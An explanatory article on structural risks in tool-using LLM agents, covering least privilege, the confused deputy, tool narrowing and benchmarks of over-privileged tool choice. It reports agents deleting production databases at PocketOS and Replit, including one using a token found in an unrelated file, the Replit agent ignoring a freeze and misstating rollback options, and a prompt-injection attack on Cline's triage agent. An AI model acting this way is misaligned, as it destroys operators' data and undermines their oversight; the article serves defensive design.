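# Structural risks in LLM agent design: over-permissive tools, accumulating context and retry loops

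## How a tool-using agent works and what makes a risk structural

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model choose actions step by step, carries them out and returns the results to the model. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and manage cloud servers. As Joshi (2026) points out in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a language model on its own only writes text. It needs ordinary code around it to build its input, run the actions it requests, handle errors and decide whether to continue. Engineers call this code the harness, or sometimes the scaffold.

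Some of an agent's failures begin in the model, which may misread a request or make up a fact. Others come from how developers built the agent. They may give it tools that permit more than the task needs, let its history grow until the model ignores or loses earlier rules, or set no limit on retries. These faults are structural because an engineer can find them in the design before the agent runs.

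The word "harness" also has an older use, for software that runs a model through a set of test tasks and grades it. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) separates the two by timing, since an agent harness acts while the task is still going on. De Macedo gives four conditions for an agent harness: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters and leaves the model's input, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. A spending cap in the code meets the last condition, but an instruction asking the model to be careful does not.

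### One turn of the loop

Take an invented example, a customer-support agent that handles refunds for a shop. It has three tools:

- `run_sql(query)` runs a database query, on a credential that can both read and write.
- `send_email(to, body)` sends an email.
- `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` pays money back to a customer.

The agent's instructions and tool descriptions take up 6,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,500 more. A token, roughly a short word or part of one, is the unit providers use to count and price a model's input and output. When a call fails, the harness retries it until it succeeds. The agent received the rule "refunds above $100 need approval" in the conversation.

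Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The agent then works as follows.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model receives at one call: instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation and any earlier tool results.
2. The model returns either text for the customer or a tool call, here a request to run `run_sql` with a query that looks up the order.
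3. The harness reads the tool's name and arguments out of the reply and runs the function.
4. The harness appends both the request and its result to the history.
5. The harness decides whether to continue. Because the last reply contained a tool call, it sends the model the longer context and the cycle starts again.

On the second pass the model might return a call to `issue_refund`, and on the third a message telling the customer the money is on its way. That message contains no tool call, so the loop ends. Joshi calls the whole sequence a turn, and each request to the model, together with the tool runs that follow it, a step.

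The loop takes very little code. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* reduces it to a `while` loop that checks one field of the model's reply, the reason the model stopped writing. As long as that field reads "tool_use", the application runs the tools and sends everything back. In this bare form, the model's output determines when the work ends. The developer has to add any effective bound, meaning a limit on steps, time or money that holds whatever the model outputs. Anthropic has built an iteration limit into the loop for tools that run on its own servers, such as web search. An application that hits the limit gets a "paused" reply and can resend the conversation to continue.

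A harness of this kind sends the whole history with every request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, builds each new prompt by adding the latest items to the end of the previous one. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined for one call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. When the history passes a threshold, Codex therefore replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

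### Who controls what

The model learns about a tool only through its schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose and permitted arguments. The refund tool's schema might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer for an order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars"}
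    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The model cannot see the code behind the schema. Real schemas have the same structure. The ones Bolin prints include schemas for a weather tool that takes a latitude and longitude, and a `shell` tool that takes a command to run on the user's computer.

Between the model's reply and an effect in the world stand several parts, and different people control them.

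| Part | Who controls it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that trained it | Which tool call or text comes out for a given context |
| Harness | The agent's developer | What enters the context, which tools exist, whether a call runs, when the loop ends |
| Tool server | Whoever operates the service behind the tool | What the operation actually does and which checks come first |
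| Credential | Whoever issued it, from the options the service offers | Which data and operations the service will accept |

The harness has the longest list of duties. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds controlling where the agent stores its state, when it validates its work and how it recovers from failures, and treats all of these duties as what turns a bare model into an agent. Joshi treats the model as untrusted and describes its reply as "a request, not a decision". The same caution applies to web pages, project files, extensions and text from other agents, which all enter the harness from outside.

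An agent's tools can be less restricted than a developer expects. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Bolin writes that the sandbox covers only that tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. The last check is usually the credential (a password or access token) sent with a request. A service that receives a valid credential generally carries out the operation, whether the request came from a person, a script or an agent.

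### What makes a risk structural

A structural risk is a way an agent can fail that someone can identify from its design before it runs. The design includes the agent's tools, its credentials, its rules for keeping history and the paths its control flow can take. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to agents that loop endlessly. It calls the failure structural and counts only loops whose cause can be inferred from the source code.

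A model's mistake, by contrast, is specific to one run. For example, the model might put the wrong order number into a tool call, but it may get the number right on the next run with the same design.

An ordinary coding bug makes a program behave differently from what the programmer intended. Bolin gives an example from Codex, where an early version listed outside tools in an inconsistent order and so lost the savings from reusing earlier computation. The fix made the code do what the programmers had intended. A structural fault can exist in code that has no bugs. For example, an access token that opens every project in a company's account may work exactly as its issuer specified.

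Unlike an attack, a structural fault can do harm without an adversary, and this difference affects the choice of remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends better prompts for reasoning errors but calls for "hard architectural safeguards" against infinite loops. Its table of remedies for loops lists both hard limits and prompts meant to break the loop.

In a real incident these categories meet, because a structural fault usually lies idle until something sets it off.

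### A fault that a mistake set off

Over-permissive tools violate least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Jerome Saltzer formulated it in 1974. A common example is an account that only makes backups, which doesn't need permission to install software. The principle is hard to follow exactly because the permissions a system offers are often broader than the task requires.

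In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to tell Railway, the company's cloud host, to delete a storage volume. The founder, Jer Crane, said that the deletion took nine seconds, that there was no confirmation step, and that the token was meant only for adding and removing web domains. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging (test) environment. A model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, though a wrong guess does fit what happened.

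In Railway's version of events, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also writes that the token had access to the entire account, the broadest level available, and that the process for creating tokens did not make the narrower options obvious. Railway's API also deleted volumes immediately, with no undo, while its web dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse the same action. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

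The same wrong guess could have done less harm under a different design. If the token had covered only the staging environment, Railway should have refused to delete a production volume. If the delay had already been in place, Crane could have reversed the deletion. Instead, for more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The agent's rules banned destructive git commands (git is a system for tracking versions of code) unless the user asked for them, but that ban was text in the context, and no code enforced it against this request.

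### A fault that an attack set off

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the model acts on them as if they came from its operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers can close by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the text it is given. David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule the attack out, and should use ordinary code to limit what the system can do when an attack succeeds.

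The open-source coding tool Cline shows what can happen without such limits. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an agent to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The agent ran whenever any user opened a report, could run shell commands and read and write files, and had the report's user-written title in its prompt (Willison, 2026). According to the dates in *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, anyone with a GitHub account could exploit this until 9 February 2026. An unknown actor reportedly used the weakness as a step towards obtaining publishing credentials (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1680*). On 17 February someone used a token that was still valid to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed a separate program, OpenClaw, that users had not asked for.

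Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious, revoked the token the same day and found no evidence that user data had leaked. The harm was modest, but that seems to have depended on what the intruder chose to install. Sorting reports only requires reading titles and attaching labels. An agent limited to those actions could have received the same hidden instruction and attached the wrong label.

Security practitioners take prompt injection seriously even though few harmful incidents have been recorded. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that in August 2026 it topped the non-profit OWASP's list of LLM risks for the third year running. The ranking is better read as expert judgment than as a measure of the harm done.

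### Where the boundary is disputed

The PocketOS case could be blamed on a weak model more than a weak design, and some evidence supports that view. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks where a less powerful tool was enough. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 used a needlessly powerful tool less than 10 percent of the time, and other models did so more often. The model clearly affects how often an agent uses more power than it needs. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) traces incidents with coding assistants to limits in the models' reasoning, handling of context and training. It attributes 122 incidents, 22.3 percent, to agents that satisfied a stand-in for the goal, for instance by removing a failing test's error without fixing the software.

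If *p* is the chance that a run triggers the fault and *h* is the average harm when it does, the expected harm over *n* runs is *n* × *p* × *h*. A better model lowers *p*. But if *p* falls tenfold and the company responds by running ten times as many tasks, the expected harm stays the same unless *h* also changes. The agent's design affects *h* more than the model does, because it determines what a credential can access and whether an action can be undone.

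*p* depends on more than the model. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the agents turned to powerful tools more often after other tools had failed, so an unreliable tool raises *p*. Under attack, *p* is hardly fixed, because the attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. Newer models have not reduced *p* to zero. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report from July, describes Claude Opus 5 mistaking a live database for a test one and destroying it. The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data. This single report doesn't establish a rate, but it shows the same kind of accident with a later model.

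It can be hard to tell which part of an agent caused a failure. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, recount a case from Anthropic in which a research agent kept missing information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools until it added detailed records of each run. Ge and colleagues conclude that programs, configuration and tool interfaces together determine an agent's behaviour, which means the model's effect cannot be cleanly separated from the design's.

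Asking what a reviewer could have seen beforehand avoids only some of this trouble. Nobody could have predicted the wrong guess from PocketOS's design. A reviewer could have found out what the token gave access to, but the token was in a file unrelated to the task, so a reviewer who looked only at the tools the developer meant the agent to use would have missed it.

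## How tool definitions give an agent too much power

A tool's name and description show only part of the power it gives an agent. The PocketOS token, for instance, could do far more than the company's founder thought. To work out what an agent could do with a tool, a reviewer has to look at four layers:

- the function the tool offers, such as reading a record or deleting one
- the range of arguments its schema accepts
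- the credential it runs under
- the data it returns to the model

### How each layer can exceed the task

Suppose a shop wants an agent to look up a customer's order, and the developer installs a ready-made tool that can also cancel orders. The tool can then do more than the task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* has a similar example, in which a developer picks a mailbox extension to summarise emails, but the extension can also send them.

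A read-only tool can still accept too wide a range of argument values. If `lookup_order` takes any order number in the shop, the agent can read other customers' orders too.

Excess permissions in a tool's credential are harder to notice. The tool's code may only read one order but connect to the database through an account that can also change and delete records. As long as the code works as its programmer intended, the extra permissions have no visible effect.

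Even a read-only tool that finds the right order may return the whole database row, including the customer's home address and the staff's private notes, when the model needs only the price and the delivery date.

The first three layers together determine what the agent can do through the tool. Let *F* be the set of operations that the tool's code will carry out with the arguments it accepts, and *C* the set that the credential allows. The agent can do whatever lies in both sets, *F* ∩ *C*. But if a request bypasses the tool's code, only *C* limits it, as happened at PocketOS when the agent sent a request of its own.

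### Excessive agency

OWASP's list of LLM risks groups most of these faults under "excessive agency". The category rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the entry covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. OWASP lists excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy as the three main causes.

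OWASP's 2025 edition named the same three causes and gave an example of each. A tool has excessive functionality if it is meant to run one particular shell command but fails to block others. It has excessive permissions if it should act for one user but logs in with an account that can open everybody's files. An agent has excessive autonomy if it takes a high-impact action, such as deleting a user's documents, without anyone confirming it.

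Functionality covers both the function and the range of arguments it accepts, and permissions correspond to the credential. Autonomy depends on the harness and the outside service as much as on the tool, since the harness or the service could stop a call and ask for approval. Returned data has no separate cause in this scheme and fits better under sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the 2026 list.

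Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' votes alone. For 2026, the security company Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the project also collected 7,714 incidents, classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, and gave this data a quarter of the weight. Excessive agency ranked high in both the votes and the incidents, but prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. The incident count isn't a rate per agent, so it would grow as companies deployed more agents, even if developers built each one just as carefully.

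In the OWASP (2026) announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommends assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls on what it can access and do, which covers accidents as well as attacks.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. In screenshots that SFist (2025) describes, the agent wrote that it had disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

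The best evidence about the design is a post by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, quoted in Fortune (2025). He confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and said this should never be possible. The main fault therefore seems to lie in the credential layer, because an agent doing development work had access to live data. We can only infer which credential and command it used.

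The function and argument layers must also have been broad enough to allow the deletion. The agent could delete data, and no limit on the arguments confined it to test data. The code freeze was apparently an instruction to the model. If the platform had enforced it in code, the database would have rejected the change. Returned data played no obvious part in the deletion.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that includes database changes, so the agent may have been mistaken about the options. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also explained the deletion by saying it had "panicked instead of thinking", and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this account is weak evidence about the cause.

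Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving rollbacks and adding a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases narrows the agent's access, and the planning mode lets users enforce a freeze without relying on the model to follow instructions.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, classifies the Replit incident differently. This separate list for agents has categories for tool misuse and for abuse of identity and privileges, but it uses Replit as the example for "rogue agents", a category it associates with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The agent ignored instructions and made a false statement about the rollback, which gives that reading some support. Still, separate databases would have prevented the loss whether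 the agent was rogue or mistaken.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

As far as anyone has reported, no outsider gave instructions to the agents at PocketOS or Replit. An agent that reads text from strangers has a further problem that operating-system designers knew about decades before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

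1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, in a directory called SYSX.
2. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in the same directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there.
3. Users could tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output by typing the name of a file.
4. One user typed the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX.
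5. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the file, destroying the billing information.

The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the engineers. It needed the engineers' authority only for the statistics file, but it had no way to specify which authority the operating system should apply to each file. Hardy therefore calls it a confused deputy.

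Security researchers call this ambient authority. A program names an object and an operation, and the system checks whether any permission the program holds would allow the operation. The request doesn't identify the person the program is acting for.

Hardy finds problems with each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and might gain more. The fault is structural because the output code was correct when its programmer wrote it and became wrong when the engineers granted the new permission.

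The refund agent has the same structure. Its database credential belongs to the shop, while the customer's message supplies order numbers, email addresses and sometimes whole instructions. A customer could write, "Please also check order 10482482 and tell me the address on it." If the model complies, the database receives a valid query from the shop's account and returns a stranger's address. The customer could not have queried the database directly. A mistyped order number could have the same result.

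An agent is also harder to protect than the compiler was. The compiler took one file name from the user and used it in one known place. Any text a model reads, including web pages and earlier tool results, can determine which tool it calls and what arguments it passes. A programmer can't list every place where outside text might influence what the agent does.

Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have directed it to the billing file without a capability for that file too.

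### Rewriting `run_sql`

A refund agent needs to look up what the customer bought, what it cost, when it arrived and whether the shop has already refunded it, but the agent's `run_sql` tool lets it do far more than that.

| Layer | What `run_sql` permits | What a refund needs |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Reading, adding, changing and deleting records | Reading one order |
| Arguments | Any SQL text | One order number |
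| Credential | Reading and writing the shop's database | Reading a few columns of one table |
| Returned data | Every column of every matching row | Item, price paid, delivery date, refund status |

With write access, the agent could change the price of the $40 kettle to $400 and then refund $400. A payment service that checked the refund against the recorded price would not detect the overpayment. The developer can remove this power in five steps.

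A developer can narrow a tool to one named operation, for example by replacing `run_sql(query)` with `get_order(customer_id, order_id)`. The server then runs one fixed query, and the model can supply only the two values. The server's old credential can still delete everything, so a mistake in the server's code could give the model much of that power back.

**2. Arguments should have types and limits.** The server accepts an order number only if it is exactly eight digits. This check rejects a fragment of SQL but not a valid order number that belongs to someone else.

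**3. The server sets the customer's identity.** The developer removes `customer_id` from the schema, and the server takes it from the logged-in session, so nothing the customer or the model writes can change it. This comes close to Hardy's capability, because the session both identifies the customer's orders and gives permission to read them.

**4. Use a read-only credential.** In a database such as PostgreSQL, the developer can create an account for this tool and grant it access to particular columns:

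```sql
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, item, amount_paid,
              delivered_on, refund_status)
ON orders TO refund_agent;
```

If a bug in the tool let someone run any query, this account still could not change an order or read a home address. But it could read other customers' purchases, because only the server's query limits results to one customer. A database rule that restricts rows by customer would prevent that.

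**5. Return fewer fields.** The query selects the four facts the agent needs, and the server sends nothing else to the model.

The model now receives this schema:

```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one of the current customer's orders.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
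    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The code on the server repeats the check on the order number and adds the customer's identity:

```python
def get_order(args, session):
    order_id = args.get("order_id")
    if not isinstance(order_id, str) or not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]{8}", order_id):
        raise ToolError("order_id must be eight digits")

    row = read_only_db.fetch_one(
        "SELECT item, amount_paid, delivered_on, refund_status "
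        "FROM orders WHERE order_id = %s AND customer_id = %s",
        (order_id, session.customer_id),
    )
    if row is None:
        raise ToolError("no such order for this customer")
    return row
```

The agent's other two tools would need similar changes. `send_email` accepts any address, so the agent can send what it has read to anyone. The server could fill in the customer's address instead. It could also compare the amount in `issue_refund` with the price paid, and hold any refund above $100 until an employee approves it.

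### Why the server has to check the schema's limits

A refund tool can issue a refund of 5,000 even if its schema includes `"maximum": 100`. The harness sends the schema to the model as a description of what it should write, but the model may still output a larger amount. If the harness passes that amount to the payment service with a valid credential, the refund goes through unless some code checks it against the limit.

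Some model providers can force a reply to match parts of a schema, which helps with types and formats. But a schema cannot show that an order belongs to a particular customer, because that depends on the shop's records. It also does not affect requests that reach the service by another route.

OWASP recommends "complete mediation", which means checking every request to an outside system against the security rules. It advises developers to have the outside system, rather than the model, decide what to allow. Some developers add a separate policy system that inspects calls as the agent runs. According to SC Media, the 2026 list also counts tool schemas as hidden context, which is material that the model receives but users aren't supposed to see. OWASP tells developers to assume that users can discover it and not to rely on it as the only control over authorisation.

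### What happens to surplus data

When a tool returns more data than a task needs, the agent can pass the excess to outsiders. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file-reading tool returns the full transaction record, and the agent emails the auditor the card number and security code as well.

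Lin and colleagues call this data over-exposure and define it with sets:

*D*<sub>OE</sub> = (*D*<sub>trans</sub> \ (*D*<sub>nec</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>int</sub>)) ∩ *D*<sub>total</sub>

Here *D*<sub>total</sub> is everything the first tool retrieved, *D*<sub>trans</sub> is what the agent sent on, *D*<sub>int</sub> is what the user meant to send, and *D*<sub>nec</sub> is what the receiving tool needed. The over-exposed data *D*<sub>OE</sub> is whatever the agent retrieved and sent on that the user had not asked for and the task did not require.

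To measure it, Lin and colleagues built four agents for office work, software development, social platforms and data analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and had 121 functions in total, which the researchers adapted from real tools and filled with simulated data. They mapped 608 chains of calls that began by reading a user's data and ended by sending something to a third party. They then wrote about five prompts for each chain, labelled the data each prompt had not asked for, and recorded whether it reached the recipient. Three language models voted on whether the task required each field. People checked a sample of these judgments and found that about 97 percent of the flagged fields were unnecessary.

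The agents over-exposed data in 347 of the 608 chains, or 57 percent, and in 1,158 of 3,035 prompts, or 38 percent. The data-analysis agent did so in 39 percent of its chains, and each of the other three in more than 60 percent. In the prompts that led to over-exposure, 65 percent of the fields the agents sent on were surplus. The share across all prompts would be lower.

The researchers tested their own agents, using prompts written to push them along a chosen chain. The 57 percent therefore shows how many routes can leak, not how often commercial agents leak in ordinary use. The experiment measured what agents passed on, which depends on the model as well as the tools. GPT-5.1 sent no surplus data in most runs, although about 6 percent of the prompts failed to trigger the intended chain.

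If a tool retrieves only data that the user meant to send or the task requires, *D*<sub>OE</sub> is by definition empty, whatever the model does. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend splitting tools that return many fields into single-purpose functions. They also suggest filtering out unneeded fields before data leaves the agent, which would suit a tool that the developer cannot change.

### The case for broad tools

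Developers have good reasons to build broad tools. Lin and colleagues attribute the oversupply of data partly to a wish for flexibility, and note that users' requests can be too vague for a developer to know what data they will require. With `run_sql`, the refund agent could check whether other customers had also returned kettles from the same batch, even if no developer had anticipated the question and written a tool for it. A broad tool can also save tokens, because it needs only one schema where a narrow design may need dozens.

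Open-ended tools are most clearly useful for coding agents. A shell tool like the one in Codex can run whatever compiler or test program a project uses, and no developer could write a named operation for each of them in advance. OWASP tells developers to avoid open-ended tools "where possible", which allows for such cases.

Narrowing tools takes work, because someone has to write and test each operation and revise it when the database changes. Some legitimate requests will also fail. If a customer received the broken kettle as a gift, the order is in another person's account, so `get_order` finds nothing and an employee has to take over. Hardy met the same difficulty at Tymshare, where every added restriction on opening files broke other legitimate programs. The rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

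Hardy also reports that systems built on capabilities from the start were usually smaller than conventional ones, because a single mechanism replaced several. His company made such a system, so he is describing a product he designed. He adds that when systems combined capabilities with older mechanisms, the disadvantages sometimes outweighed the gains. A company that connects an agent to an existing database is closer to this second case.

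How narrow a tool should be depends mostly on how well the developer can predict the work. A refund agent handles a few kinds of request and pays out money, so named operations are worth the effort. An agent that helps analysts explore sales figures may need free-form queries, but its developer can still narrow the credential and the data, for example by giving the agent read-only access to a copy of the database without personal details. In the earlier notation, *F* stays large and the limit comes from *C*.

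A team can also keep a broad tool and require human approval. Google's guidance for app developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommends approval for all high-impact operations, along with fewer and more specific tools. But approval takes up an employee's time, and people who approve many routine requests may stop reading them closely.

A developer could also keep both tools, with `get_order` for ordinary refunds and `run_sql` for everything else. The agent could still do everything `run_sql` allows, and the model's output would determine when that tool runs.

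## Why agents choose stronger tools than they need, and how to limit them

A refund agent that has both `get_order` and `run_sql` can look up an order with either one. The risk `run_sql` adds depends partly on how often the model picks it when `get_order` would be enough. Researchers have measured such choices in simulations. Developers can try to improve the choice with instructions, labels or training, or add a check outside the model that blocks calls the task doesn't need.

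### How ToolPrivBench measures the choice

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* calls the fault over-privileged tool selection, which means choosing a more powerful tool while a weaker one that would do the job remains untried. Let *p*(*t*) be the privilege level of tool *t*, and let *U*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) be the tools that are sufficient for task *x* and that the agent has not yet ruled out at step *i*. Choosing tool *t*<sub>h</sub> at that step is over-privileged if

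there is a tool *t*<sub>l</sub> in *U*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) with *p*(*t*<sub>l</sub>) < *p*(*t*<sub>h</sub>).

An agent may therefore use a powerful tool once it has ruled out every weaker one that would work.

The benchmark built on this definition, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three weaker and three stronger. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a stronger one. Two language models judged whether each tool was sufficient. Human reviewers then discarded scenarios in which a weaker tool could not complete the task or the difference in privilege was unclear.

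All the tools are simulated. The first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. A second call to the same tool succeeds. The stronger tools work the first time. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark counts the scenarios in which it uses a stronger tool before it has tried all three weaker ones.

In one scenario from *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to record a new reporting manager for an employee. One of the weaker tools makes the change through the HR system's standard interface, which sends notifications and keeps an audit log. One of the stronger tools skips those steps and writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to change every company directory at once. When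 the agent calls the standard interface, it gets an error about scheduled maintenance. If it then uses the database tool, that choice is over-privileged because it hasn't tried two other HR tools.

### What eleven models did

Six of the eleven models chose over-privileged tools in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rates were highest for two small open models, Qwen3-8B (64.9 percent) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (55.9 percent), and below 10 percent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

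Even GPT-5.2, which chose a stronger tool than it needed in only 9.7 percent of scenarios, did so more often as failures accumulated. It chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in another 13, and after trying two in another 35.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* suggests that repeated errors make a model less certain that the weaker tools can do the job. The benchmark records only the model's choices, so this explanation is a guess, but Parkinson and colleagues confirmed that failures can affect those choices. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-30B-A3B called a stronger tool in 6.1 percent of scenarios. When the weaker tools failed once, it made an over-privileged choice in 63.4 percent. Failures made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

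ToolPrivBench also sorts the scenarios by what makes the stronger tools excessive:

- They use administrator rights.
- They skip validation or approval.
- They expose surplus data.
- They make lasting changes where temporary ones would do.
- They affect more users or systems than the task concerns.

Most models chose stronger tools than they needed most often when those tools gave administrator rights or skipped checks. Qwen3.5-397B did so in 42.4 percent of the scenarios with administrator rights and 45.7 percent of those with skipped checks, but in 13.1 percent of those where the stronger tools affected too many users or systems. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so most often when the stronger tools made lasting changes, in 16.5 and 6.6 percent of scenarios respectively, although Claude's figure comes from only six scenarios.

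### Instructions and training

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not stop them from choosing over-privileged tools. After this training, Ministral-8B refused far more harmful requests, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. This is to be expected because a request such as updating an employee's manager is legitimate, and the only problem is that the model uses a stronger tool than it needs.

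The researchers also added a security instruction to the prompt, telling the agent to prefer minimal permissions and to retry at the same privilege level before moving up. This lowered the rate, but the effect weakened as failures accumulated.

Training models directly on which tool to use worked better. The researchers first trained three small models on 1,994 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and receives a score for each. A model gained 1 point for finishing with only weaker tools and lost 1 point for using a stronger tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of choosing stronger tools than it needed fell from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, while its scores on three general tests hardly changed.

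In both training and testing, each weaker tool failed once and then worked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning that a second call always succeeds, which real tools do not guarantee. A fixed penalty for powerful tools could also discourage a model from using one when the task requires it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) addresses this by defining how much authority each task needs and penalising only the excess.

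### Telling the model how powerful each tool is

Parkinson and colleagues tried a simpler remedy in October 2026. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models, with a label added to each tool's description giving its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. In the reporting-manager scenario, the standard HR tool is labeled "write, cost 3/10" and the direct database tool "administer, cost 8/10". The models were free to ignore the labels.

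They compared the labels with the benchmark's ordinary prompt, its security instruction, and the labels and instruction together. As a control, they gave the tools labels in the same format that stated a typical response time. If those had worked equally well, the improvement would have come from the extra text rather than the information about privilege.

Labels about privilege reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, with a reduction on every model that made such choices at a measurable rate. Response-time labels did not significantly reduce the rate on any model. On DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised it from 18.6 to 30.7 percent, partly because the model then used tools in scenarios where it had called none before.

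The largest reduction from labels alone came on Qwen3.5-397B. Its runs ended as follows, in percent of scenarios:

| What the model received | Stronger tool before trying all weaker ones | Stronger tool only after trying all weaker ones | Finished with weaker tools alone | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 38.4 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 4.0 |
| Response-time labels | 42.5 | 36.2 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
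| Privilege labels | 19.1 | 53.9 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Security instruction | 9.9 | 43.6 | 39.5 | 7.0 |
| Privilege labels and instruction | 2.9 | 36.4 | 51.1 | 9.6 |

ToolPrivBench counts only the runs in the first column of results as faults, and privilege labels halved those. But most of the runs that the labels changed moved to the next column, where the agent tried each weaker tool once, received three errors and then used a stronger tool. The agent still didn't need the stronger tool, because any weaker one would have worked on a second call.

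The likely reason is that labels show which tool has less power but not what to do when that tool fails. The security instruction includes advice to retry at the same level. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B with labels alone tried all three weaker tools and then forced the change. With labels and the instruction, it called the first tool again and succeeded. Across the benchmark, the combination raised the share of tasks the model finished safely from 18.8 to 51.1 percent, its best result on any model that often chose stronger tools.

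The combination was not best for every model. GPT-5.2 safely finished 68.9 percent of tasks with the instruction alone and 65.8 percent with labels added. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool under any condition, but it completed only 19.9 percent of tasks with the ordinary prompt. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. An employer might want that for a payroll change, though it counts as a failure to finish in the benchmark.

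### What the simulations leave untested

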